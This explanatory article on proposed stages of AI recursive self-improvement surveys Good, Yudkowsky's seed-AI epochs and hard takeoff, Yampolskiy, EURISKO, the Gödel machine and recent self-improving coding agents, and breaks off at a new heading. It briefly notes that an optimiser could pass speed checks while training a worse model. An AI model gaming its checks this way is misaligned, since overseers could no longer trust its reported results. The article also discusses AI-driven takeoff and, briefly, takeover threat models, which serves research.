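# From optimiser to intern to genius programmer: the proposed stages of AI self-improvement and whether they are plausible

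## What the proposed stages are and what they claim

The proposed stages of AI self-improvement are those an artificial intelligence would pass through if it could work on its own design. It would begin as a mechanical optimiser of code, then become something like a junior assistant, then a brilliant programmer, and finally a programmer whose work no human can follow. These stages are part of a larger hypothesis, the intelligence explosion, which holds that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. For half a century the hypothesis was a matter for theorists. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how, within a few years, self-improvement went from an old abstract idea to something that AI companies were starting to pursue.

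### One job at four stages

Speeding up training code, a routine piece of AI engineering, shows how the stages differ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Mythos 5 later achieved a speedup of nearly 70 times on a task of this kind.

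This is work for the optimiser stage, at which a system improves code against a fixed score that it does not choose. Anthropic set speed as the goal and chose which checks the program had to pass. If a faster program trained a slightly worse model in a way the checks missed, it would still score higher.

At the intern stage, an engineer asks the system for a specific change to the same program, such as saving a copy of the model every thousand steps so that a crash does not waste a whole run. The change should not affect the results. The system finds the right files, makes the change, runs the program and reports back. This takes more understanding than making the program faster, because no single number measures whether the change is good. But a person chooses the task and checks the work.

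A system at the genius stage chooses problems and invents methods at or above the level of the best human programmers and researchers. Without being asked, it might study the training program, conclude that speed hardly matters because the model learns too little from each page of text, and invent a training method that needs a tenth of the data. Experts could understand why the method works, although none of them had thought of it. This stage requires what AI researchers call research taste, which is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach.

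Anthropic describes its own staff's careers in similar terms. New engineers fix a broken export button, more experienced ones find out why a network slows under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. In mid-2026 the company still saw large gaps between its models and people in choosing goals.

At the last stage, called beyond-understanding, the system gives engineers a training program that produces a far better model. They can confirm that it works by running it, but no human can work out why it works, even with time and help. Conitzer compares this to an alien intelligence with poor intuition about ordinary mechanics, which might predict the outcome of any given experiment with moving objects and still be unable to conceive of the wheel.

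### What an AI changes when it improves itself

Most of what present-day AI models can do is stored in their weights, a very large set of numbers, rather than in code that anyone wrote. The phrase "an AI that rewrites its own code" therefore does not fit them well if it means a program that edits its own source file. Engineers write training code and collect data, chiefly text. The training code has the model predict the next piece of text, compares the prediction with what follows, and slightly adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be better. Another program, the scaffold, surrounds the finished model and lets it act. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an AI agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

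An AI can therefore improve itself by editing its scaffold or by changing its weights. A scaffold edit might add a better testing tool or a better way of splitting up a large task. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes the common method, in which agents edit their own scaffolds and keep whichever variant scores higher. Editing a scaffold is much cheaper than training a large model, but the fixed weights limit what it can achieve. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) argue that rewriting the scaffold can extend the set of tasks a system solves, but that the gains must eventually reach a limit if the model stays the same, and that retraining the model can raise this limit. Running more copies does not help much. When they tried 30 agents from one model family, there was at least one task that none of them solved, and on 23 of the 55 tasks most of the agents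 failed.

The other route is to help train a successor. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists what models already contribute: they generate training data, evaluate checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and steer training runs. Conitzer tried a small version of this as an ordinary user, giving an AI a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and improved the result when asked. The new model was far less capable than the one that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer takes the trial to show that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but not that it can find radically new ideas.

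An AI that builds a successor does not itself change, so the "self" in "self-improvement" is loose. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes the meaning of "self" its central question. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) in effect replies that the word describes only the structure of the process, which feeds back into itself, and has no philosophical implications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the process may involve a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and on that view the thing that improves itself may be a laboratory. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the field's progress modestly, saying it had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*).

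### Good's argument, and two terms

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument behind the ladder. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The fuller version, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has three steps:

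1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the reasoning that leads from the second step to the third. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed it, then it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers points out that this assumes intelligence is a single thing that one can measure and compare between systems. It also assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to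 stop. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, though the growth in intelligence depends on this.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than every human designer, somewhere around the genius stage. The lower stages of the ladder address the separate questions of how a machine would get that far and whether it could do any of the work itself. Good did anticipate the top of the ladder, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

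The process in Good's third step is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities that it or its successor uses to make further improvements. An AI that gets better at chess by practising does not qualify, because chess skill does not help it to improve again. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says that the system must get "better at getting better", and rules out a system that merely acquires more memory of a kind it already has. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, likewise holds that repeated optimisation alone is not enough. Wen finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

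Some writers define recursive self-improvement more strictly. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said in 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. Conitzer's working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 also had difficulty deciding what the term should cover. Conitzer observes that if recursive self-improvement includes AI speeding up some of the steps while people do the rest, it already seems to be happening.

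The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defines it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The paper sorts a seed AI's development into several lists of "epochs" and also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is an example of weak self-improvement, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains that do the learning stay the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI would need some intelligence before its ability to modify itself was of any use, and that its programmers would do nearly all the work early on.

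A later definition on the forum LessWrong describes a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Developers trained the language models of 2026 on text and only later used them for AI development, so these models can take part in recursive self-improvement without being seed AIs in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Three claims in one ladder

The prediction that AI will advance through the four stages combines three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. The order claim is that systems pass through the stages in the stated order. The propulsion claim is that the abilities gained at one stage are enough to reach the next without new human ideas. The smoothness claim is that capability rises through the stages without long halts or sudden jumps.

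The stages could occur in the proposed order even if AI did not drive itself from one to the next. An optimising compiler is a program that translates human-written code into fast machine instructions, and programmers can run it on its own source code. Yampolskiy estimates that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that the gains would stop after a few more passes, so the compiler would never become an intern. If people then invented language models, which do intern work, and after another long wait made a further discovery that produced geniuses, the stages would have come in order. But people would have made every advance, with long waits between sudden jumps. Self-improvement might also stop at a later stage. J. S. Hall (2007) notes that if humans can build an AI equal to a human, that AI can presumably build another equal, but it does not follow that either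 can go on improving without limit.

AI could drive its own improvement without going through the stages in order. For example, a system might be far above human level at inventing training methods but below it at handling routine requests. If its methods are enough to train a successor that can do both, AI has driven the improvement, but the genius stage came before the intern stage. If the successor also appears suddenly after a long stall, the smoothness claim fails too.

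Real systems already mix the stages in this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model behind both names solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which looks like work for the genius stage. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier Claude model at tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence came from an optimiser-stage task, its own constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

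Whether propulsion holds may depend on how capable a system is at the start. *Dalek* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zelikman and colleagues in which a language model runs an "improver", a program that improves other programs, and then applies the improver to itself. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models.

Smooth progress can also come from causes other than AI improving itself. Anthropic reports that Claude models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Human researchers with new ideas and companies buying more chips could produce a steady rise like this on their own, with abilities arriving in any order. AI does seem to have contributed, however. Salvaggio cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one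 year by as much as they would earlier have risen in two, and that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the speed-up. METR attached substantial uncertainty to these figures, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, the propulsion claim requires AI to supply new ideas as well as faster coding.

How smoothly AI improves is a separate question from how fast it improves. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time for the length of task that models can complete at about four months, which is an eightfold rise in a year without any jump. *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list, argued that a seed AI would advance by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to keep the self-improvement going or does not. It allowed, however, that the machine might be slow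 enough for people to watch a snap in slow motion. Chalmers separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion for a similar reason, and says each step from human-level AI to superintelligence could take decades.

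## How the stages were first written down and how they are defined today

Yudkowsky worked out the stages of AI self-improvement between 1998 and 2002 and divided them differently each time he described them. The names optimiser, intern and genius programmer are shorthand. Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky drafted in 2002 and published in 2007, is the fullest early account and describes similar stages in different words.

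The closest early wording is in *Re: Geniebusters*, an April 1999 mailing-list message in which Yudkowsky replied to a website about what it would take to write a program that works as a coder. He imagined a "coder drone" that can write code but cannot act as architect or foreman, and also mentioned human-equivalent coding and "entirely transhuman coding". These resemble the upper three stages of the ladder, but he did not present them as a sequence. He expected even the drone to outprogram the whole human race, because an AI would write most code almost by reflex, and he doubted it would stay a drone for long.

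### Early versions, 1998 to 2001

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, at first drew only one dividing line, between AIs that understand their own architecture, the overall plan by which a program's parts work together, and AIs that do not. An AI without this understanding can "only optimize optimizers", that is, make existing routines more efficient. An AI that has it can give itself new abilities or design a better AI. Yudkowsky expected development to stall at this line. His evidence was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in a new field. One program is weak evidence, and he called his view that this would be the last stall "just a guess".

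*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a schedule for the stages on either side of the dividing line, with 2010 as the target date for greater-than-human intelligence. One step was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen, which could read and rewrite any program, including its own. He expected this compiler and the system after it to produce superbly optimised designs but no wholly new ones. Later, a project called Elisson would add creativity, and the resulting AI would redesign itself until it passed human intelligence. Open-source volunteers and a whole AI industry would do much of the work between these stages, so the optimiser comes first but does not turn into the creative AI by itself.

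By August 2001 Yudkowsky had cut the schedule to three stages, which he described in a mailing-list message, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In the first, programmers try to build a general intelligence while the system modifies itself unintelligently, using EURISKO-style rules that improve other rules. In the second, the system begins to use its general intelligence to modify itself, coming to understand its own design and replacing its programmers' code with its own machine code. In the third, teaching or extra computing power brings its skills, especially in design, up to human level and beyond. Yudkowsky thought the third stage would probably go faster than the others, since people would by then be teaching the AI more than programming it.

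The milestones within the first stage were small. In one, the system would form the concept "three billiard balls" by itself, in a simulated world where the concept was useful. Yudkowsky guessed that people could teach the system tic-tac-toe at about this point, or even earlier. The ladder's optimiser fits into this stage, but the intern and the genius don't clearly fit into either of the other two. By the end of the second stage, the AI has rewritten all of its own code, although its design skills are still below human level.

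The same message defines a "hard takeoff" as under way once an AI has begun to improve itself without significant further human input, on a path that will not halt until it is well past human intelligence. The definition does not specify a speed. It combines the propulsion claim with part of the smoothness claim, since it rules out halts but allows sudden jumps.

Yudkowsky stressed that a hard takeoff is not defined as beginning when an AI first edits its own code or when it finishes the second stage. He said that a cautious planner should assume that humanlike intelligence will take a great deal of work and arrive only in the third stage, but that for safety, people should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in either of the earlier stages. He thought it would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it was a person's equal. He believed that he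 knew how to build enough for a hard takeoff, but he did not know how much of it was necessary.

### The scales of 2002

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky replaced the single sequence with four parallel scales, each divided into "epochs", because he thought a precise account of an AI's development needed all four. He expected an AI's first contributions to its own design to look much like the optimiser stage. It would improve small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that the programmers supplied. He thought even a weak AI could be useful for this fiddly work because people find it boring.

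One scale concerns how well the AI understands code. Yudkowsky's term is "holonic" understanding, which means grasping how the small parts of a system serve the larger wholes to which they belong. It has four epochs:

1. The AI can change code only in ways that leave the algorithm, the procedure that the code carries out, as it was. Optimising compilers do this, and Yudkowsky did not count it as real understanding.
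2. The AI has simple beliefs about what code is for, and can change algorithms to suit.
3. The AI can connect measures of its own thinking, such as how fast it retrieves a concept and how useful the concept is, to particular algorithms. It can therefore invent new algorithms and test them.
4. The AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can trace it down through its own thinking to its source code. It can invent a process that adds to its intelligence in a new way, and build it in.

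Yudkowsky illustrated the second epoch with a stack, a store from which a program always takes the newest item first, like plates from a pile. A programmer can build a stack as an array, with the items side by side in memory, or as a linked list, in which each item stores the location of the next. An AI at this epoch understands what the two versions have in common. In 2002 he judged that no existing AI could work this out for itself.

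An intern needs this kind of understanding to change one part of a program without breaking another. The compiler clearly belongs to the optimiser stage, and an AI that can add new processes to its own mind is approaching the genius stage. An AI that invents algorithms to raise a given measure is harder to place. Yudkowsky ranked this ability above understanding what code is for, but if the measure is fixed, the AI would still be in the optimiser stage. He also warned that an AI able to invent algorithms might not invent good ones, or any better than its programmers', so a high place on this scale is not enough to make a system a genius.

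Another scale concerns whether the AI's improvements run out:

1. The AI has a fixed set of routines. Once it has applied them wherever they fit, it has nothing left to do.
2. The AI searches for improvements, much as a simple chess program searches through possible moves. More computing power sometimes finds more of them, but the cost rises exponentially.
3. The AI can always see many possible improvements, though perhaps minor ones, and the programmers usually upgrade it before it has tried them all. Only their upgrades make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement.
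4. The AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement.

If each further step of a search takes ten times as much computing as the one before, searching three steps deeper takes a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky added that no amount of computing power would let such a system conceive of other kinds of improvement. Both fixed routines and plain search belong to the optimiser stage. An intern has plenty of useful work but depends on people to open up new areas, as in the third epoch. Only in the fourth does the AI sometimes supply what the propulsion claim requires, so it could still stall. Yudkowsky's "ladder question" is whether an AI at one stage can see enough opportunities to reach the next.

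The next scale concerns who drives progress, the AI or its programmers:

1. A programmer working with the AI achieves no more than one with an ordinary optimising compiler.
2. The AI can improve a handful of components. This shows how far the project has come, but does not noticeably speed it up.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, but nearly all overall progress comes from the programmers' creativity. Yudkowsky called this "strongly" programmer-dominated development.
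4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. He called this "weakly" programmer-dominated.

Strongly programmer-dominated development describes the intern stage well. A laboratory where AI wrote nearly all the code would still be at that stage if people supplied the ideas. Weakly programmer-dominated development falls between the intern and genius stages, because the AI has ideas of its own but people still have better ones.

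A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. An AI that invents algorithms, but worse ones than its programmers do, ranks high on understanding and may rank near the bottom on who drives progress. The ladder combines the scales into one sequence, which is accurate only if systems rise on all of them at roughly the same time.

Yudkowsky's last scale, overall intelligence, gives a reason to doubt that they would. It begins with "tool-level" AI, which either follows behaviour that programmers specify directly or learns a single field by a preset method. The next level is "prehuman" AI, which has some mindlike behaviour. He wrote that a general kitchen robot might qualify but a toaster oven would not. "Infrahuman" AI has the same basic character as human intelligence and is substantially inferior overall, though it may excel in a few fields.

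Yudkowsky thought an AI with a built-in sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched them in general. People can sense sights and sounds but not code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. An AI could also make up for a lack of skill with effort. Compilers already outdo people on most low-level code because they are fast and can't get bored, though a person may still do better on a short stretch where speed is critical. If he was right, a brilliant AI programmer might appear before an AI with the general competence of an ordinary assistant.

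### Where the lists stop

None of the four scales reaches human level. Yudkowsky noted this and named the obvious next epochs. The AI would contribute about as much as the programmers, and then more. Its self-improvement would become open-ended, able to continue without programmers because each round would reveal enough improvements for another. Its overall intelligence would become human-equivalent and then "transhuman".

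He left these epochs out of the lists because AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. After earlier claims that machines would equal people fell short, researchers had become reluctant to discuss human equivalence, let alone anything beyond it. He also tried to keep his descriptions of the epochs separate from the question of whether AI could reach them, so that sceptical readers could accept the distinctions without the prediction. He did not expect progress to end where the lists did, and argued later in the paper that a long halt at exactly human level would be too great a coincidence.

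The lists therefore cover only the approach to the genius stage. Adding the missing epochs would complete that stage but not define the beyond-understanding stage, because the epochs are defined by comparing the AI's contribution with people's. A system could contribute far more than its programmers while writing code that they could understand.

### What later schemes measure

Yampolskiy's taxonomy of 2015 classifies self-improving software by how deeply a program changes itself. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels:

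1. In self-modification, the code changes but the program gets no better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to escape detection.
2. In self-improvement, the program gets better at its task, usually by adjusting itself against a well-understood measure of success. Its basic algorithm is unlikely to change much, and its gains dwindle, like those of a compiler run on its own code.
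3. In recursive self-improvement, the program can replace its whole algorithm with a different approach, and do so repeatedly. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

The middle level matches the optimiser stage, and the top level requires something like the genius stage. The intern stage has no matching level, because much of an intern's work leaves the intern's own abilities unchanged. Yampolskiy does discuss improvement by mixed teams of people and AI, which he calls indirect recursive improvement. He regards computer scientists who use steadily better software to build better AI as a limited version of this, but hesitates to call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves stay the same.

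Yampolskiy also distinguishes two ways a system could find improvements. It could search every possible program up to some length and keep one that it can prove is better. This is certain to find a better program if there is one, but it is infeasible because an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10<sup>170</sup> possible strings of just 100 characters. Alternatively, the system could know enough science to engineer and test its own replacement. Yampolskiy says the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

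*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* (2018) sorts improvements by the part of the system that changes: its hardware, its learning, its code or its goals. Improvements at these levels can come in any order. According to the paper, returns diminish at each level, but many small gains across all four could add up to a mild form of superintelligence even without recursion. If so, a system might become very capable without being good at redesigning itself.

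AI companies and forecasters tend to define stages by the human work that an AI can do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, names its goals after jobs, first an "automated research intern" and then an automated AI researcher. These names are close to the ladder's, but the upper stages differ, because an automated researcher of average ability would choose its own problems without being a genius.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses milestones that run from coding to research to everything else. The *Timelines Forecast* that accompanied AI 2027, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, defines the coding milestone as a "superhuman coder", an AI that completes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as its company's best engineer. The definition includes running experiments but not thinking them up or deciding which matter most, so it does not require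 research taste. The forecasters still expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as a typical researcher at a leading company.

The group later replaced this milestone with the "automated coder", which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as the full automation of coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a more practical test, which is whether a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update from the project applies this test to the leading AI company.

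The two descriptions are not equivalent. A company might prefer to keep the AI because losing it would do more damage, even if its engineers were still better at some coding tasks. The company could then pass the test before it had fully automated coding. An advantage of the test is that it concerns a decision about all of a company's work, which a score on short exercises may not predict.

The automated coder is like an extraordinarily fast and skilled intern, because the milestone does not require it to choose what to work on. The next major milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, corresponds to the genius stage because it can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers. The last milestone, superintelligence, is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

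| Scheme | What it measures | Lowest step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2002) | Understanding of code, whether improvements run out, who drives progress, overall intelligence | Optimising compiler or simple tool | Just short of human level |
| Yampolskiy (2015) | How deeply a program changes itself | Altered code that works no better | Repeated replacement of the whole algorithm |
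| OpenAI's goals | Which research job an AI can do | Research intern | AI researcher |
| AI Futures Project | How much human work an AI can take over or surpass | Automated coder | Superintelligence |

None of these schemes measures whether people can understand what an AI has made. Superintelligence is closest to the beyond-understanding stage, but it is defined only by how well the AI performs. A superintelligent programmer might write code that any engineer could follow, and a much weaker system might produce a program that works for reasons nobody can find.

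## The optimiser stage: improving code against a fixed score

A system at the optimiser stage improves a program by trial and measurement. It repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a change, such as doing two calculations in a different order, and makes a copy of the program with that change.
2. It runs the copy on a set of tests.
3. It measures the result, for example the running time in seconds. A copy that gives wrong answers fails, however fast it is.
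4. It keeps the copy if the score beats the best so far, and otherwise discards it. The next proposal starts from the version it kept.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run, and a system tests three proposed changes, each on a separate copy. One copy takes 90 seconds, one takes 95, and one takes 70 but gives a wrong answer. The system keeps the 90-second copy and tries to improve that. It doesn't need to understand the program, because it chooses which changes to keep by their test results alone.

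The loop has to test every proposal, so the search becomes impractical if good changes are too rare. The loop can also get stuck when a useful change makes the program worse at first. For example, storing a program's data in a new way may slow the program down until someone also rewrites the code that reads the data. A system that tries one change at a time and accepts only improvements will reject the first change and never reach the second. Many systems therefore keep a collection of versions, including some that are not the best so far.

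Optimisers from the 1980s and the 2020s use much the same loop. They differ mainly in where the proposals come from.

### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler takes its proposed changes from a fixed list. Its developers choose changes that nearly always help, such as doing a calculation once instead of repeating it a thousand times with the same answer, so the compiler can usually apply them without measuring whether they helped.

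Yampolskiy's illustrative gains for a compiler run on its own source code, given earlier, were 20% and then 3%, so the second gain is 15% of the first. If each later gain is also 15% of the one before, the third pass adds 0.45% and the fourth about 0.07%. The total speedup is then

1.20 × 1.03 × 1.0045 × 1.0007 × … ≈ 1.24

A job that took 124 seconds would take 100, and further passes would hardly change that.

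The gains shrink because a compiler can change how fast a program runs but not what it does. The faster compiler therefore applies the same rewrites as the slower one in less time. In the strictest case, the gains end after a single pass, because the new compiler produces an exact copy of itself from the same source code. A compiler that searches for rewrites until its time runs out can do a little better, since extra speed lets it search further. But it has usually tried the most promising rewrites already, and self-improvement keeps going only if each gain leads to another of about the same size.

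A bigger gain would need a different method. Comparing every item with every other is a simple way to sort a list, but it takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. A compiler might make this method run 1.24 times as fast. A programmer could replace it with one that needs only about 20 million comparisons, which is 25,000 times fewer.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to get past this limit by letting a program change its own rules for making proposals. His earlier program AM used fixed rules to invent mathematical concepts by altering and combining ones it already had. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After its first 200 discoveries, the share of its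 new concepts that were any good dropped from 62.5% to less than 10%. It started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that the heuristics he had written for sets were inadequate for numbers.

In EURISKO, the successor to AM, Lenat stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that one heuristic could rewrite another. In an example from his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, one heuristic recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied this to a second heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The altered rule's conditions were met much more often, but the rule was never any more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

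EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Players choose about 50 features for each ship and can build up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for general lessons in the result. Johnson reports some 10,000 battles. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of a few big ones. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

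Lenat did part of the loop's fourth step himself. Each morning he read EURISKO's results from the night, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other.

EURISKO was also much less successful at changing itself than its design might suggest. Lenat let the program change its control code, which decides what to work on next, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". Its changes to heuristics also failed at first, because each heuristic consisted of two blocks of code, sometimes over a page long, and a random change to a long block nearly always breaks it. Lenat split the blocks into small, labelled pieces, which cut the average length from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, drew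 the general lesson that a discovery program needs a close match between how it stores ideas and what those ideas mean. In EURISKO's case, a person did most of the work of finding that match, although the program sometimes defined new kinds of piece itself.

EURISKO achieved less in fields that people had already explored. In about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to either field. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left little for such a shallow search to find. According to LessWrong's article on the program, EURISKO was greatly limited because people had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for every new field. This limitation led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge.

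EURISKO could rewrite its own rules, which a compiler can't, but it still depended on people for the ideas those rules worked on. Almost all the evidence about EURISKO comes from Lenat, who kept the source code to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in public archives after a search that began in 2023. A programmer called seveno4 has since published a version in *EURISKO* that anyone can run.

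### The Gödel machine

Neither program could reliably predict which changes to itself would help. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most rigorous answer, the Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the score it is meant to raise. While one part of the program does ordinary work, another searches for proofs. The machine switches to a new program if it finds a proof that switching now will lead to a higher expected score than searching for longer. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

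Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, notes that such proofs are hard to construct in practice. One reason is the size of the search, since ten possible next lines at each point in a proof give 10<sup>50</sup> possible proofs of fifty lines. A more basic difficulty is that the value of a change often depends on facts that nobody can write down as axioms. For example, whether a new training method produces a better language model depends on the patterns in a vast amount of text, and researchers find out by training the model. A better theorem prover would speed up the search but would not supply those facts. Yampolskiy takes a further obstacle from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine would therefore struggle to verify that a successor which reasons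 as it does will always reason correctly, and for lack of a proof it could pass over an excellent change indefinitely.

### Language models inside the loop

Later systems went back to judging changes by measurement, and used language models to propose them. A model trained on a lot of human code proposes far fewer senseless changes than EURISKO did, and it can suggest a different method as well as a faster version of the existing one.

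The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, is the experiment with a self-applied "improver" described earlier. The improver began as a short program that asked GPT-4 for several better versions of another program and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers scored the improver itself by averaging the results of the programs it produced, then had it improve its own code. GPT-4 rewrote it to use more elaborate search methods, such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early on to avoid getting stuck. Only the improver's code could change, while GPT-4's weights, the tasks and the scoring method stayed the same. The gains continued over the few rounds that the researchers ran, too few to show where they would have levelled off. But programmers had known these search methods for decades and they were in GPT-4's training data,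 so the loop was applying existing knowledge and could not add to it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on one program at a time. An engineer marks the parts of the program that it may rewrite and supplies the code that computes the score. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and a database keeps a varied set of good versions to build on. Neither the scoring code nor Gemini's weights change during the search.

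AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method dating from 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It also made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster. That operation takes up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so the total training time fell by 1%. This was self-improvement, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but Google DeepMind described such gains as moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

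The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the same month, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with a benchmark. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, the program that surrounds the language model. The researchers scored each version on tasks from SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. For example, it gave itself better tools for editing files and learned to produce several fixes and choose between them.

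An archive of older versions was important to this result. Some of the best agents descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents, and the system performed much worse when it could build only on its latest version. It also performed worse when the researchers stopped the agent that wrote the changes from improving, so some of the gain came from self-improvement. The benchmark, the rules for choosing which version to build on, and the weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change.

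The Darwin Gödel Machine still had half of its tasks unsolved at the end. Anthropic reports that AI models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years. Better scaffolds contributed to that improvement, but most of it probably came from new models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not make.

In 2026, these loops were applied to more of the training process. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for about two days on the code that trains nanochat, a small language model. The agent could change the training code but not itself or the score, which measured how well the trained model predicted new text. It found about 20 improvements, and Karpathy reported that all of them also worked on a larger model. Together, the improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

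The Chinese company MiniMax had its model M2.7, also released that month, help train itself. M2.7 updated its memory and added skills to its scaffold to help with training experiments, then adjusted its learning process based on the results. Here the weights were no longer frozen, at least between training runs.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

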